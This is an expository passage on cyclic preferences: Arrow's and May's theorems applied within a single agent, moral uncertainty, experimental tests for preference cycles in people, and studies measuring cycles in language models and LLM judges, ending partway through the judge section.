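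The same can happen with a laptop buyer's criteria. Suppose one laptop is ten grams lighter than its rival and costs £500 more, while another is a kilogram lighter than its rival and costs £5 more. In both pairs, one laptop is lighter and the other is cheaper, but a sensible buyer might choose the cheaper laptop in the first pair and the lighter one in the second because of the size of the differences. A buyer who knows only the rankings has no such reason to treat the two pairs differently, and an agent that counts how many criteria favour each laptop always treats them alike.

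The ban on dictators also needs care when there is only one profile. If the judge adds up the original scores, the result is Dina, Ellie, Fumi. This is also the ranking by depth, so depth meets the definition of a dictator even though all three criteria went into the sum. Aanund Hylland made the same point about voters, noting that a person who agrees with the group in the only profile may just have been on the winning side each time. This explanation is less plausible for a long and varied list, because depth would also have to win many comparisons in which both other criteria oppose it.

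### Should criteria count equally?

The economist Prasanta Pattanaik raised a different objection in a 2018 letter that Lahiri quotes. Majority rule appeals to us largely because it treats voters alike, but a person who decides by several criteria has no compelling reason to give them equal weight, even if all we know is how each criterion ranks the options. Lahiri replies in part by citing a 2006 experimental study by Zhang, Hsee and Xiao, which found evidence of majority rule in individual decisions. Pattanaik's objection, however, is about how people have reason to choose, not how they do choose.

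The objection is strong against May's 1952 theorem, which assumes that all criteria count equally. It is much weaker against Arrow's theorem, which allows unequal weights and excludes only a dictator. Arrow's theorem also covers rules that change the weights from one pair of options to another, such as giving safety more weight when comparing cars than when comparing chairs.

Unequal weights may give the same verdicts as equal weights, as in the earlier example of three criteria with weights of 48, 48 and 4 percent. With more criteria, weights can change many verdicts without ruling out cycles. If every criterion has less than half of the total weight, a weighted majority can cycle when there are enough options. A criterion with exactly half of the weight has a veto.

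Pattanaik's point is therefore a good reason not to copy a democracy's voting rules into an agent. It offers a way around Arrow's theorem only if the weights multiply the sizes of differences instead of votes. This requires the agent to be able to compare a gain on one criterion with a loss on another.

### Can an agent compare gains across its own criteria?

Arrow worked with rankings alone because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. A single agent seems better placed to compare its own criteria, since the same mind considers price and quality. Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson argued in 2000 that engineers often compare degrees of preference directly, so Arrow's theorem applies only indirectly to their work. Maarten Franssen disputed this in 2005.

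Okasha's best example of such a comparison is Bayesian reasoning, which ranks theories by multiplying each theory's prior probability (how plausible it was before the evidence) by its likelihood (the probability of the evidence if the theory is true). The table shows two possible sets of evidence.

| | Prior | First likelihood | First product | Second likelihood | Second product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
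| Theory 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Theory 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| Theory 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.12 | 0.036 |

Both sets of evidence rank the theories in the same order by likelihood, but the final ranking is 2, 3, 1 with the first set and 1, 3, 2 with the second. No rule that used only the rankings could produce both results. Multiplying prior probability by likelihood gives each theory one number, so the final ranking cannot cycle. Morreau's argument about fixed criteria does not apply here, because the likelihoods depend on the data and the prior probabilities can differ between scientists. The rule escapes Arrow's theorem only because it uses more information than rankings contain.

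The philosopher Jacob Stegenga objected that most criteria in science do not allow such comparisons, because two criteria must share a scale to be compared. Okasha agrees that comparisons are often unavailable but denies that they need a shared scale. It is enough for each criterion to have a true zero and no negative values, so that percentages make sense. Suppose one theory is 20 percent simpler than another and fits the data 10 percent less well. Multiplying simplicity by fit favours the simpler theory, since 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and this result does not depend on the units. Okasha cites a 1997 proof by Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark that this much comparability is enough to avoid Arrow's result.

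The agent still has to decide how much each percentage counts. If it cubes the measure of fit before multiplying, the result is 1.2 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.87, and the theory with the better fit wins. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science whose work started this debate, held that scientists can weigh the same criteria differently without being irrational. Arrow's theorem leaves no acceptable rule, but if the criteria are comparable, there are many, as Kuhn thought, and the agent has to choose among them.

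Whether an agent can make these comparisons depends on what its criteria are for. A delivery company can express fuel and time in money because it cares about both for the sake of profit. Someone choosing between a friend's trust and a better job may have no such common goal. Even within one person, nothing guarantees a rate for trading one criterion against the other. A designer who writes such a rate into a program has made the value judgement for it.

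Grades with a shared meaning are an intermediate case. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem, 2026) considers this case in science, where the debate over Arrow's theorem continues.

### Uncertainty between moral theories

An agent that is unsure which moral theory is right faces the same difficulties. Some moral theories only rank actions, and those that measure how good actions are may have no common unit. William MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem* (2016) proposes that such an agent should treat the theories as voters. Each theory's vote counts in proportion to the agent's credence in it, so Pattanaik's objection to equal weights does not arise.

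Weighted majority voting can still cycle if no theory has a credence of at least one half. Some rules avoid the problem by following majority voting when one option beats all others and another method otherwise. MacAskill objects that, under these rules, an agent who prefers A to B may stop preferring A after new evidence makes it more confident in a theory that ranks A above B. He instead recommends a version of Borda's rule that weights points by credence. That version violates Arrow's independence condition.

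Christian Tarsney replied in *Normative Uncertainty and Social Choice* (2019) that Borda's rule treats every step in a ranking as equally large, although a theory that only ranks actions doesn't specify how large the steps are. He also objected that the rule's result depends on how the agent divides up its options.

Suppose an agent has 60 percent credence in a theory under which it should keep a promise, and 40 percent in a theory under which it should break the promise to help a stranger. With these two options, keeping the promise wins by 60 points to 40. Now suppose the agent can reach the stranger by taxi or by bus, and both theories rank the taxi slightly higher. With two points for first place and one for second, weighted by credence, keeping the promise gets 120 points, helping by taxi 140 and helping by bus 40. The agent now breaks the promise, only because helping was split into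 two options.

MacAskill's remedy is to measure how much of the space of possible actions each option takes up, so that the taxi and the bus together count as much as a single option of helping. Tarsney doubts there is a natural way to do this without letting irrelevant details affect the choice.

He suggests a rule based on majority comparisons, the uncovered set. If there are no ties, the rule eliminates option A when some option B beats both A and every option that A beats. In the example, only keeping the promise remains. When three options form a cycle, all three remain, and the agent needs another way to choose among them.

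### Several people with several criteria each

Many decisions involve both a group and a set of criteria. In *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*, List considers a committee whose members each rank industrial policies by economic growth, employment and ecological sustainability. If any combination of rankings is possible, combining three members' rankings on three criteria is the same problem as combining the rankings of nine voters. Arrow's theorem then leaves only rules under which one member's ranking on one criterion always prevails.

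Discussing one criterion at a time can solve only part of the problem. People's rankings by growth alone may be single-peaked even if their overall rankings are not, and majority voting on growth would then avoid cycles. But List proves that even if the members' rankings are single-peaked on every criterion, any rule that meets the other conditions makes one criterion dominant. Whenever all members prefer one policy to another on the dominant criterion, the committee must also prefer that policy, whatever the members think about the other criteria.

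The proof reduces the committee to a single agent:

1. Consider only the cases in which all members agree with one another on each criterion. Identical rankings are always single-peaked, so all of these cases are allowed.
2. The committee now has one ranking for growth, one for employment and one for sustainability, and these can be any rankings at all. By Arrow's theorem, one criterion dictates.
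3. Independence extends this result to cases in which the members disagree about other options or other criteria.

So a committee can agree completely about how the policies compare on each criterion and still face the same problem as an individual whose criteria conflict. List describes one kind of rule that is still available, in which the committee ranks the criteria by importance, votes on the most important one and uses the next only to break ties. This avoids a dictator among the members, but they have to agree on the ranking, and political parties often disagree more about which issues matter most than about the best policy on each issue.

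Comparisons between people do not solve List's problem by themselves, and neither do comparisons between criteria. The committee needs suitable versions of both.

### Can fixed values produce a cycle?

So far, transitivity has been a condition that an agent should meet. The philosopher Larry Temkin questions this for moral value in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), where he contrasts two views. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on the outcome itself. On the Essentially Comparative View, it can also depend on what the outcome is compared with. Temkin thinks that the first view leads to transitivity and the second allows cycles.

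Muñoz replies that fixed values are not enough for transitivity. He divides the usual version of the Internal Aspects View into three claims:

- One outcome is better than another if its value is higher.
- The value of an outcome stays the same whatever one compares it with.
- Values can be put in order like numbers on a line.

Transitivity follows from all three claims together, but not from the first two alone. Dina's value can be a fixed set of scores, 10, 0 and 1. If one value counts as higher than another when it is higher on most criteria, the three philosophers form a cycle even though their values are fixed. The cycle comes from the way the judge combines the scores.

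Since Muñoz rejects majority voting as a moral principle, he looks for more plausible rules that have the same effect. He finds one in Temkin's own example of choosing a fireplace:

| | No fireplace | Simple fireplace | Better fireplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0 | $800 | $1,100 |
| Comfort | none | medium | high |

The better fireplace seems worth another $300, and the simple one seems worth $800 compared with none. But $1,100 may seem too much to spend on any fireplace, so the buyer prefers none to the better one. The costs and comforts stay the same. The buyer decides by comfort unless the difference in cost is large. Tversky's employer, who ignores small differences in IQ, follows a similar rule.

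Muñoz treats a well-known problem in population ethics in the same way. In a series of 100 populations, the first has 10¹¹ people with a quality of life of 100, and each later population has ten times as many people with a quality of life one point lower. Each step seems an improvement, yet the first population seems better than the last, in which lives are barely worth living. Temkin concludes that the relevant factors depend on which populations are compared. Muñoz instead gives each population two fixed scores, for average and total wellbeing. Ranking two populations by average if their averages differ by at least 99 points, and by total otherwise, produces the same cycle.

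Another of his examples concerns criteria that apply to some options and not to others. Three possible worlds contain different people, with these levels of wellbeing:

| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | does not exist |
| Betty | does not exist | 20 | 5 |
| Chico | 5 | does not exist | 20 |

Suppose one world is better than another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody, and that existing is neither better nor worse for a person than not existing. Only Alan exists in both world A and world B, and he is better off in A, so A is better than B. Likewise, B is better than C because only Betty exists in both and she is better off in B, and C is better than A because only Chico exists in both and he is better off in C. These rankings form a cycle even though the rule gives everyone a veto. Vetoes prevent cycles when every criterion ranks every option,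 but not when the agent skips missing ratings.

Temkin could answer that a factor that matters in one comparison but not in another is exactly what he means by comparative value. Muñoz accepts that such a rule is comparative in a broad sense, but maintains that the values themselves do not change. For example, the enormous last population still contains a great deal of wellbeing, even in a comparison decided by average wellbeing. He also admits that any of his views can be rewritten in Temkin's terms, using one value that changes between comparisons. If two theories of value are equivalent whenever they agree on which things are better, as the philosopher John Broome holds, the dispute is only about notation. Muñoz suspects they are not equivalent, because a theory should have one score for each distinct way something can be good.

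When the agent is a program, an inspector can sometimes see which description fits. If the program stores several scores for each option and these stay the same on every menu, its values don't shift with the comparison, but its preferences can still form a cycle.

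## Testing a chooser for cycles: methods and results from people

Researchers can't observe the scores a person gives to each option, so a test for cycles has to rely on the person's choices. But people often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A may have a cycle, may have a consistent ranking and have made a mistake, or may have changed their mind between questions.

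### Two supervisors and their meeting places

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober illustrate the problem in *Transitivity of preferences* with two students, Jim and Bob, who each let a supervisor choose where to meet. Jim's supervisor chose the alumni centre (A) over the library (B), the library over the coffee shop (C), and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each on 20 of 30 occasions. Bob's supervisor chose A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent, and A over C 70 percent.

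Jim's supervisor had a consistent ranking on any given day, even though she looks like the irrational one. She taught in a different building on each of three days and always picked the nearer meeting place, so her choices were a mixture of orderings. Bob's supervisor can't have chosen this way. If he was nearer to A than to B 90 percent of the time, and nearer to B than to C 90 percent of the time, then he was nearer to A than to C at least 80 percent of the time.

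Researchers have used several conditions to test choices like these:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if somebody chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time. Jim's supervisor violates this condition and Bob's meets it.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: in the same situation, they choose A over C at least as often as A over B, and at least as often as B over C. Both supervisors violate this condition.
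- The triangle inequality: the probability of choosing A over B, plus that of choosing B over C, minus that of choosing A over C, is at most 1. The same must hold however one labels the options. Jim's supervisor meets this condition exactly, and Bob's violates it.

An agent can violate the strong condition without having a cycle, because some options are harder to compare than others. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies models in which choice depends on the difference in utility between two options divided by the distance between them, a measure of how different they are. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 3, 1 and 0, and the distance is 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C. The ratios are 2 for A against B, 1 for B against C and 1.5 for A against C. The agent therefore picks A over C less reliably than A over B, although its ranking never changes.

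### Adding three probabilities

The triangle inequality is easier to use as a sum:

S = P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A)

A consistent ranking agrees with one or two of these three choices, because agreeing with all or none of them would form a cycle. For a mixture of orderings, S therefore lies between 1 and 2. The upper limit is the triangle inequality, since P(C over A) is 1 minus P(A over C). The lower limit is the same inequality for the opposite cycle.

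An agent that counts criteria without error on a cyclic profile makes either all three choices every time, for a sum of 3, or none of them, for a sum of 0, depending on which way its cycle runs.

| Chooser | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks A, B, C without error | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Jim's supervisor | 67% | 67% | 67% | 2 |
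| Bob's supervisor | 90% | 90% | 30% | 2.1 |
| Majority voter, cyclic profile, no errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| Majority voter, cyclic profile, 10% errors | 90% | 90% | 90% | 2.7 |

Errors make it harder to tell a cyclic chooser from a consistent one by this sum. A majority voter who errs at a rate e on every pair has a sum of 3 − 3e, which falls to 2 when a third of the answers are errors. An agent with the ranking A, B, C that errs at rates e₁, e₂ and e₃ on the three pairs has a sum of 2 − e₁ − e₂ + e₃. Bob's supervisor may therefore have a consistent ranking and make mistakes 10, 10 and 30 percent of the time, which gives a sum of 2.1.

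If every error rate is below one half, however, no consistent ranking or mixture of rankings can bring the sum to 2.5. A sum above 2.5 or below 0.5 is therefore evidence of a cycle even if the agent makes errors. A sum between 2 and 2.5 rules out an error-free mixture, but we can't conclude more without estimating the error rates.

The test still works if the agent's preferences change partway through, as long as the experimenter mixes the three questions together. Suppose instead that the experimenter asks about A and B and about B and C in the first week, when the agent ranks the options A, B, C, and asks about C and A in the second week, when its ranking is C, A, B. The agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, so the sum is 3, although its preferences were consistent in each week.

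For a longer cycle, the test adds up the choice probabilities for all the links. If the choices come from a mixture of consistent rankings, the sum for a cycle of m options is between 1 and m − 1.

### How pooled answers mislead

Adding up answers can also hide cycles. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, constructed sets of answers that look almost the same when added up. The first two rows below come from that article, and the third from Birnbaum (2020), *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*. Each row can describe many people who answer once or one person who answers many times.

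| Answers | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% rank A, B, C; 34% rank B, C, A; 33% rank C, A, B | 66% | 67% | 67% | 2.00 |
| 66% have the cycle A over B over C over A; 34% have the reverse cycle | 66% | 66% | 66% | 1.98 |
| A third have each cycle; a third rank A, B, C | 67% | 67% | 33% | 1.67 |

The totals in the first row form a cycle even though nobody in that row has one. In the second row, the sum is within the limits for consistent rankings, although everybody has a cycle. Two-thirds of the answers in the third row are cyclic, yet the totals meet the weak condition, the strong condition and the triangle inequality. Opposite cycles cancel out in the totals, just as opposite rankings cancel out in a majority vote.

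A sum outside the limits is therefore informative, but almost any pattern of choices could produce a sum inside them. To find the cycles in the second and third rows, the experimenter has to keep the three answers from each round together.

Counting the cycles in such data is not enough either, because an agent that picks a new ranking for every choice will often produce a cycle by accident. The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far an agent is from being consistent. Regenwetter and colleagues consider a ranking of 102 options, numbered from 0 to 101, in which the higher number is always better. Reversing a single preference so that 0 beats 2 creates one cycle of three options, but reversing a single preference so that 0 beats 101 creates 100 such cycles.

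### Separating errors from preferences

Asking the same question twice provides a way to measure errors. The true and error model assumes that a person has a true preference, which stays the same for both answers, and gives the wrong answer with some probability e below one half. Errors on different occasions are independent. If a share p of people truly prefer A to B, then the share who choose A both times is

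p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

and the share who give two different answers is 2e(1 − e). Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, give an example in which 32 percent of people change their answer. The error rate must then be 20 percent. If 34 percent chose A both times, half of the people truly prefer A. If only 4 percent did, nobody does, and those 4 percent made two errors.

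With three pairs of options, there are eight possible sets of true preferences, two of them cyclic, and each pair has its own error rate. The model estimates the share of people with each set. Most of the information about cycles comes from people who give the same three answers twice. If the error rate is 10 percent on every pair, somebody who truly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will show that cycle in 73 percent of single rounds, and somebody with the ranking A, B, C will show it in 8 percent. The chance of showing it in both of two rounds is 53 percent for the person with the cycle and 0.7 percent for the person with the ranking. Repeating the questions once therefore raises the ratio of the two probabilities from 9 to 81.

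### Tversky's gamblers

Tversky ran the best-known test for cycles in 1969. He used five gambles, going in even steps from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Participants saw the chances as slices of a wheel, without numbers. He expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the slices clearly differed. Such a person would prefer each gamble to the one with the next smaller prize, but would prefer the last gamble to the first, completing a cycle. The rule resembles the one in Tversky's example of an employer who ignores small differences in IQ.

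Tversky tested 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who seemed most likely to have cycles. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between the gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times. He counted a gamble as preferred if the student chose it over the other more than half the time, and concluded that some students had cyclic preferences.

That conclusion relies on weak stochastic transitivity, which Jim's supervisor violates without ever having a cycle. Also, when Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne applied a more suitable significance test in 1985, they found that only one of Tversky's violations was significant.

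Regenwetter and colleagues then tested whether a mixture of consistent rankings could explain the same data. Six of the eight students had choice shares that violated at least one triangle inequality, but the violation was significant for only one student (p = 0.01) and borderline for another (p = 0.05). Tversky had selected these eight from 18 students, so if the other ten were consistent, chance alone would produce about one significant result.

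They also ran a new experiment with 18 students whom they had not preselected. Each student made about 800 choices across three sets of gambles: an updated version of Tversky's, one with equal expected values, and one with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Only two of the 54 sets of results departed significantly from a mixture of rankings, and both came from the same student.

Results from other studies of Tversky's gambles differ on how common cycles are. Several early replications classified about a third of their participants as having cycles by Tversky's own lenient standard. Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* reports a review of six replications in which many people violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. A person who switches between rankings could produce the same violations, so this result does not show whether those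 people had cycles.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez avoided this problem by asking every question twice and comparing whole patterns of answers. They gave the gambles to 417 students, and a version with prizes 100 times as large to another 327. Their model estimated that about 5 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second truly had a cycle among three of the gambles.

Those students saw the chances as numbers. In a second experiment, cycles were slightly more common when students saw only pie charts. This fits Birnbaum and Gutierrez's suggestion that people may see two nearly equal slices as the same size. Someone who values gambles consistently would then produce a cycle by misperceiving the slices, and presenting the options more clearly would remove it.

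Studies using other methods have also found few cycles. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008) found that very few people repeated a cyclic pattern when given the same choices again. In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) first measured each participant's preferences and then designed gambles that should have led that person into a cycle, but they observed only a few cycles.

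### Are repeated answers independent?

The significance test that Regenwetter and colleagues used assumes that a person's 20 answers to a question are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and that answers to different questions are also independent. Birnbaum objected that people may keep the same preferences for a while and then change them. In the new experiment, 15 of the 18 students gave more similar answers in rounds that were close together than in rounds that were far apart. If the answers were independent, the probability of seeing this pattern in 15 or more students would be 0.004.

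Birnbaum made up 200 rounds of answers to show how choice shares can fail to reveal a cycle. The shares are 79.5 percent for A over B, 60 percent for B over C and 59.5 percent for C over A. They sum to 1.99, so a mixture of rankings can explain them. But 71 of the rounds contain the same cycle, compared with about 55 if the answers were independent. The true and error model fits these data closely if the person truly has that cycle in 66 percent of rounds and the ranking A, C, B in the rest. No version of the model without cycles fits.

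Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) defended the original analysis in *Reply*. They applied a standard test that counts how often a person's answer to a question changes from one occasion to the next. Of 540 tests, 17 (about 3 percent) showed a significant departure from independence, fewer than expected by chance. They also showed that Birnbaum's later tests of independence had unknown false-alarm rates and did not detect the same departures in the other two sets of gambles.

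This defence answers only part of the objection. Cha and colleagues tested each question separately. Suppose a person tosses a coin before each round and then follows either a cycle or its reverse. The answers to any single question are independent from round to round, so the test detects nothing, even though every round contains a cycle. To detect these cycles, a test would need to check whether the answers to different questions within a round are related.

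*Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) reports longer experiments with 136 people. Most of them violated independence or changed their preferences during the study, but very few had systematic cycles. In earlier work by the same researchers, a few people followed one ranking perfectly for at least two blocks of questions and later followed the exact opposite ranking just as perfectly.

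The two sides therefore disagree much more about method than about Tversky's gambles. Birnbaum agrees that the evidence for cycles in choices among those gambles is weak, and thinks most of the students in the new experiment had one consistent ranking and made occasional errors.

One student is a possible exception. Among four of the five gambles, this student made the four choices that form a cycle 80, 85, 90 and 80 percent of the time. These shares add up to 3.35, which is more than the maximum of 3 that a mixture of rankings could reach. All four choices occurred together in 12 of the 20 rounds. Birnbaum calculates a probability of 0.008 for this under independence and transitivity, but notes that the result may be a coincidence because there are five ways to pick four gambles out of five.

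In simulations by Birnbaum and Quan (*Note on Birnbaum and Wan 2020*, 2020), the tests based on choice shares could not distinguish data generated by consistent preferences from data generated by cyclic ones, but the true and error model could. The simulated choosers behaved much as that model assumes, so real people may be harder to classify.

### Majority voting over payoffs

Tversky's gambles differ only in the prize and the chance of winning it, and majority voting over two criteria cannot cycle. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, came much closer to testing majority voting. They designed 11 sets of three gambles, most of which produce a cycle if a person always picks the gamble that is more likely to pay more. This is one of the sets:

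| | First payoff | Second payoff | Third payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | £15 | £15 | £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10 | £10 | £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27 | £5 | £5 | £12.33 |

Each payoff has a probability of one third. If we treat the three columns as criteria, the first ranks the gambles Z, X, Y, the second X, Y, Z and the third Y, Z, X. This is the same kind of profile as the three philosophers', and pairwise majority voting ranks X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X.

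In the experiment, each gamble had its own separate draw, so any payoff of one gamble could occur with any payoff of another, giving nine equally likely combinations for each pair. X pays more than Y in six of them, and Y pays more than Z in six. Z pays more than X in five: three in which Z pays £27, and two in which Z pays £5 and X pays £3. The cycle is the same, but Z's majority over X is narrower.

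One hundred students at the University of Warwick chose between the gambles in each pair. They then picked their favourite and second favourite from each set of three, did an unrelated task, and made all the choices again. At the end, each student drew one question at random and played the gamble they had chosen in it for real money.

Excluding one control set, 26.5 percent of the answer patterns were cycles. Choosing by coin toss would give 25 percent, so this figure alone is weak evidence that the students' preferences were cyclic. Two other results are harder to attribute to noise. In 366 of 1,000 cases, a student gave the same three answers both times, and 117 of these repeated patterns were cycles. The students who changed their answers least also averaged more cycles than the others, 6.2 out of a possible 20 against 4.6.

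Most of the cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one majority voting predicts. For the gambles in the table, 59 students had a cycle the first time, and all 59 preferred Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. Of these, 26 repeated the cycle later. Nobody showed the majority cycle both times.

Over both rounds, the students chose X over Y in 28.5 percent of cases, Y over Z in 35.5 percent and Z over X in 27 percent. These shares add up to 91 percent, just below the minimum of 100 percent for a mixture of rankings. The sum is not strong evidence against such a mixture by itself, because unequal error rates could explain a gap this small and the figures combine many people's answers.

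The choices from all three gambles provide a separate check. If a student follows a ranking drawn at random, Y comes first among the three only if it also beats Z, so students should pick Y from the full set no more often than they pick it over Z. They put Y first in 48.5 percent of cases, but chose it over Z alone in only 35.5 percent. In 97 of the 129 cases where students chose Z over Y, they ranked Y above Z once X was on the menu. Preferences that depend on the menu can explain this, but one fixed mixture of rankings cannot.

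Birnbaum reanalysed the data with the true and error model and found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 sets. All three cycles run in the opposite direction to the one majority voting predicts.

| Gambles X, Y and Z | Students who repeated the reverse cycle | Estimated share with that cycle | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| (15, 15, 3), (10, 10, 10), (27, 5, 5) | 26 | 51% | 40–62% |
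| (9, 9, 3), (6, 6, 6), (16, 4, 4) | 12 | 34% | 19–52% |
| (14, 14, 2), (8, 8, 8), (21, 6, 6) | 17 | 38% | 24–59% |

The estimate in the first row is the highest but the least reliable, because the model fits those data badly. If 37 percent of students had the majority cycle, as this estimate implies, about 13 should have repeated it, but none did. The model also assumes that preferences stay the same, but 33 students abandoned the reverse cycle between rounds and only 13 took it up. Students may have changed their minds because they ranked all three gambles between the rounds. The model fits the other two data sets well, so they are better evidence that some people really had cyclic preferences.

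The estimated share with the reverse cycle averages 18 percent across all 11 sets, which is more than earlier studies found but far from a majority.

Majority voting predicts the students' choices poorly throughout. It predicts a particular cycle in eight of the 11 sets, so a student who used the rule should have shown the predicted cycle in all eight. Its best result was in the set (12, 12, 2), (8, 8, 8), (20, 4, 4), where seven students repeated the predicted cycle. In the second and third sets in the table, Birnbaum could reject the hypothesis that more than 5 percent of students had the predicted cycle. In another set, majority voting predicts a consistent ranking, but most students did not have that ranking.

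Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, accepts that the evidence for the reverse cycles is stronger. He explains that the design's payoffs favoured the majority cycle, but the average payoffs followed an order that had led to cycles in the other direction in earlier experiments.

### Why the cycles ran backwards

The additive difference model can produce both cycles, depending on how much a large difference counts. In one version that Birnbaum considers, a person compares the payoffs column by column. To allow for the fact that an extra pound matters less when the payoff is already high, the person raises each payoff to the power 0.4. They then raise each difference to the power 1.3, so that large differences count for more than their share, and add up the results on each side:

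| Comparison | For the first gamble | For the second gamble | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 0.69 | 0.95 | Y |
| Y against Z | 1.05 | 1.30 | Z |
| Z against X | 0.98 | 1.07 | X |

This is the reverse cycle. X is ahead of Y in two columns, but getting £3 instead of £10 weighs more than both leads together. If the person raises the differences to the power 0.7 instead, small leads count for more and the majority cycle returns. The first weighting is typical of regret theory, which holds that people try to avoid large disappointments.

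This explanation works only if the students matched the payoffs by their position on the screen, even though the draws were separate. If they had considered all nine combinations, the model could not have produced the reverse cycle for these gambles. The experiment does not show which comparison the students made, because the payoffs always appeared in the same positions, but shuffling the payoffs would show it.

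Gambles are also poorly suited to detecting majority voting, because payoffs in pounds share a scale, and anyone can see that £27 is much more than £15. Zhang, Hsee and Xiao (2006) did find evidence of the rule in individual decisions. The gambles therefore show that few people count payoffs, but not how many count criteria such as intelligence, looks and wealth.

### A protocol for testing one chooser

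1. Write down the suspected rule, and use it to predict a cycle and its direction before asking anything. Choose options for which other plausible rules predict something else.
2. Describe the options clearly enough that the chooser can tell them apart, and allow "no preference" as an answer. A chooser who has to pick between equally good options will produce cycles by chance.
3. Ask about all three pairs in each round, in random order, with unrelated questions in between. Vary the position of the options, since Birnbaum and Gutierrez found a slight preference for whichever gamble came second. With a program, starting afresh for each question removes any memory of earlier answers.
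4. Run at least ten rounds, and keep the answers from each round together. Do not pool different choosers.
5. Count the rounds that contain the predicted cycle. A chooser who draws a new ranking for every choice produces it in at most 8/27 of rounds, so the chance of seeing it in seven or more of ten rounds is about 1 percent.
6. Check the sum as well, because a consistent chooser who is nearly indifferent between two of the options can also produce many cycles. A majority voter with 10 percent errors has an expected sum of 2.7. With ten rounds of independent answers, the standard error is about 0.16, too large to separate 2.7 from 2.5 reliably. With 50 rounds it is about 0.07.
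7. Repeat the test with new options, including some for which the suspected rule predicts a consistent ranking. A chooser who really uses the rule should have cycles only where the rule predicts them.

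## Testing language models for cycles

Language models are easy to test repeatedly. A model can answer the same question thousands of times, and it has no memory of earlier answers if each question starts a new conversation. Its preferences also don't drift during the test, because its parameters stay fixed.

A language model answers a question such as "A or B?" by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then sampling one token according to these probabilities. Researchers can measure a preference by counting sampled answers or by reading the probabilities. Either way, they usually record a preference for A over B if A gets more than half. This convention is itself a majority vote, which the evaluator takes over the model's possible answers.

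### Fewer cycles in more capable models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of events from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order, and pooled the answers. They then drew sets of three events at random and calculated the chance of a cycle. This chance fell sharply as scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went up. For the largest models it was below 1 percent, compared with 25 percent for choices made by coin toss.

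A list of 500 events contains about 20.7 million sets of three, so a rate of 1 percent would still mean about 200,000 cycles. Most random sets are also easy to rank, since nearly any criterion puts a fall in global poverty above an asteroid impact. The low rate is therefore weak evidence of how common cycles are among closely matched options with conflicting strengths, like May's marriage partners.

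Pooling the answers from both orders of the options also affects the result. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option had that label, though it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as indifference, and pooling turns it into an even split. Without pooling, the same habit can produce a cycle or a ranking, depending on the order of the options in each question. A model that always picks the first option will choose X from "X or Y", Y from "Y or Z" and Z from "Z or X", which is a cycle. If the last question is "X or Z" instead, the habit produces the ranking X, Y, Z.

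*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) repeated the measurement on 20 models and found that those with a strong position bias were more likely to have cycles. When the options were Quora questions, more capable models were less likely to have cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Excluding the most biased models weakened this correlation to −0.60 and the rank correlation from −0.65 to −0.43, and the rank correlation was no longer significant. When the options were work tasks from the GDPval benchmark, the correlation after this exclusion was only −0.25. These comparisons cover just 13 or 14 models, too few to show that the trend disappears, but part of it may reflect weaker models' tendency to choose options by their position.

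*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 choice experiments designed for people. The models generally satisfied transitivity, and only versions tuned for chat or for following instructions violated it.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two such judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test set. For each instruction, the judge compared the answers of three models in pairs. It saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged its verdicts.

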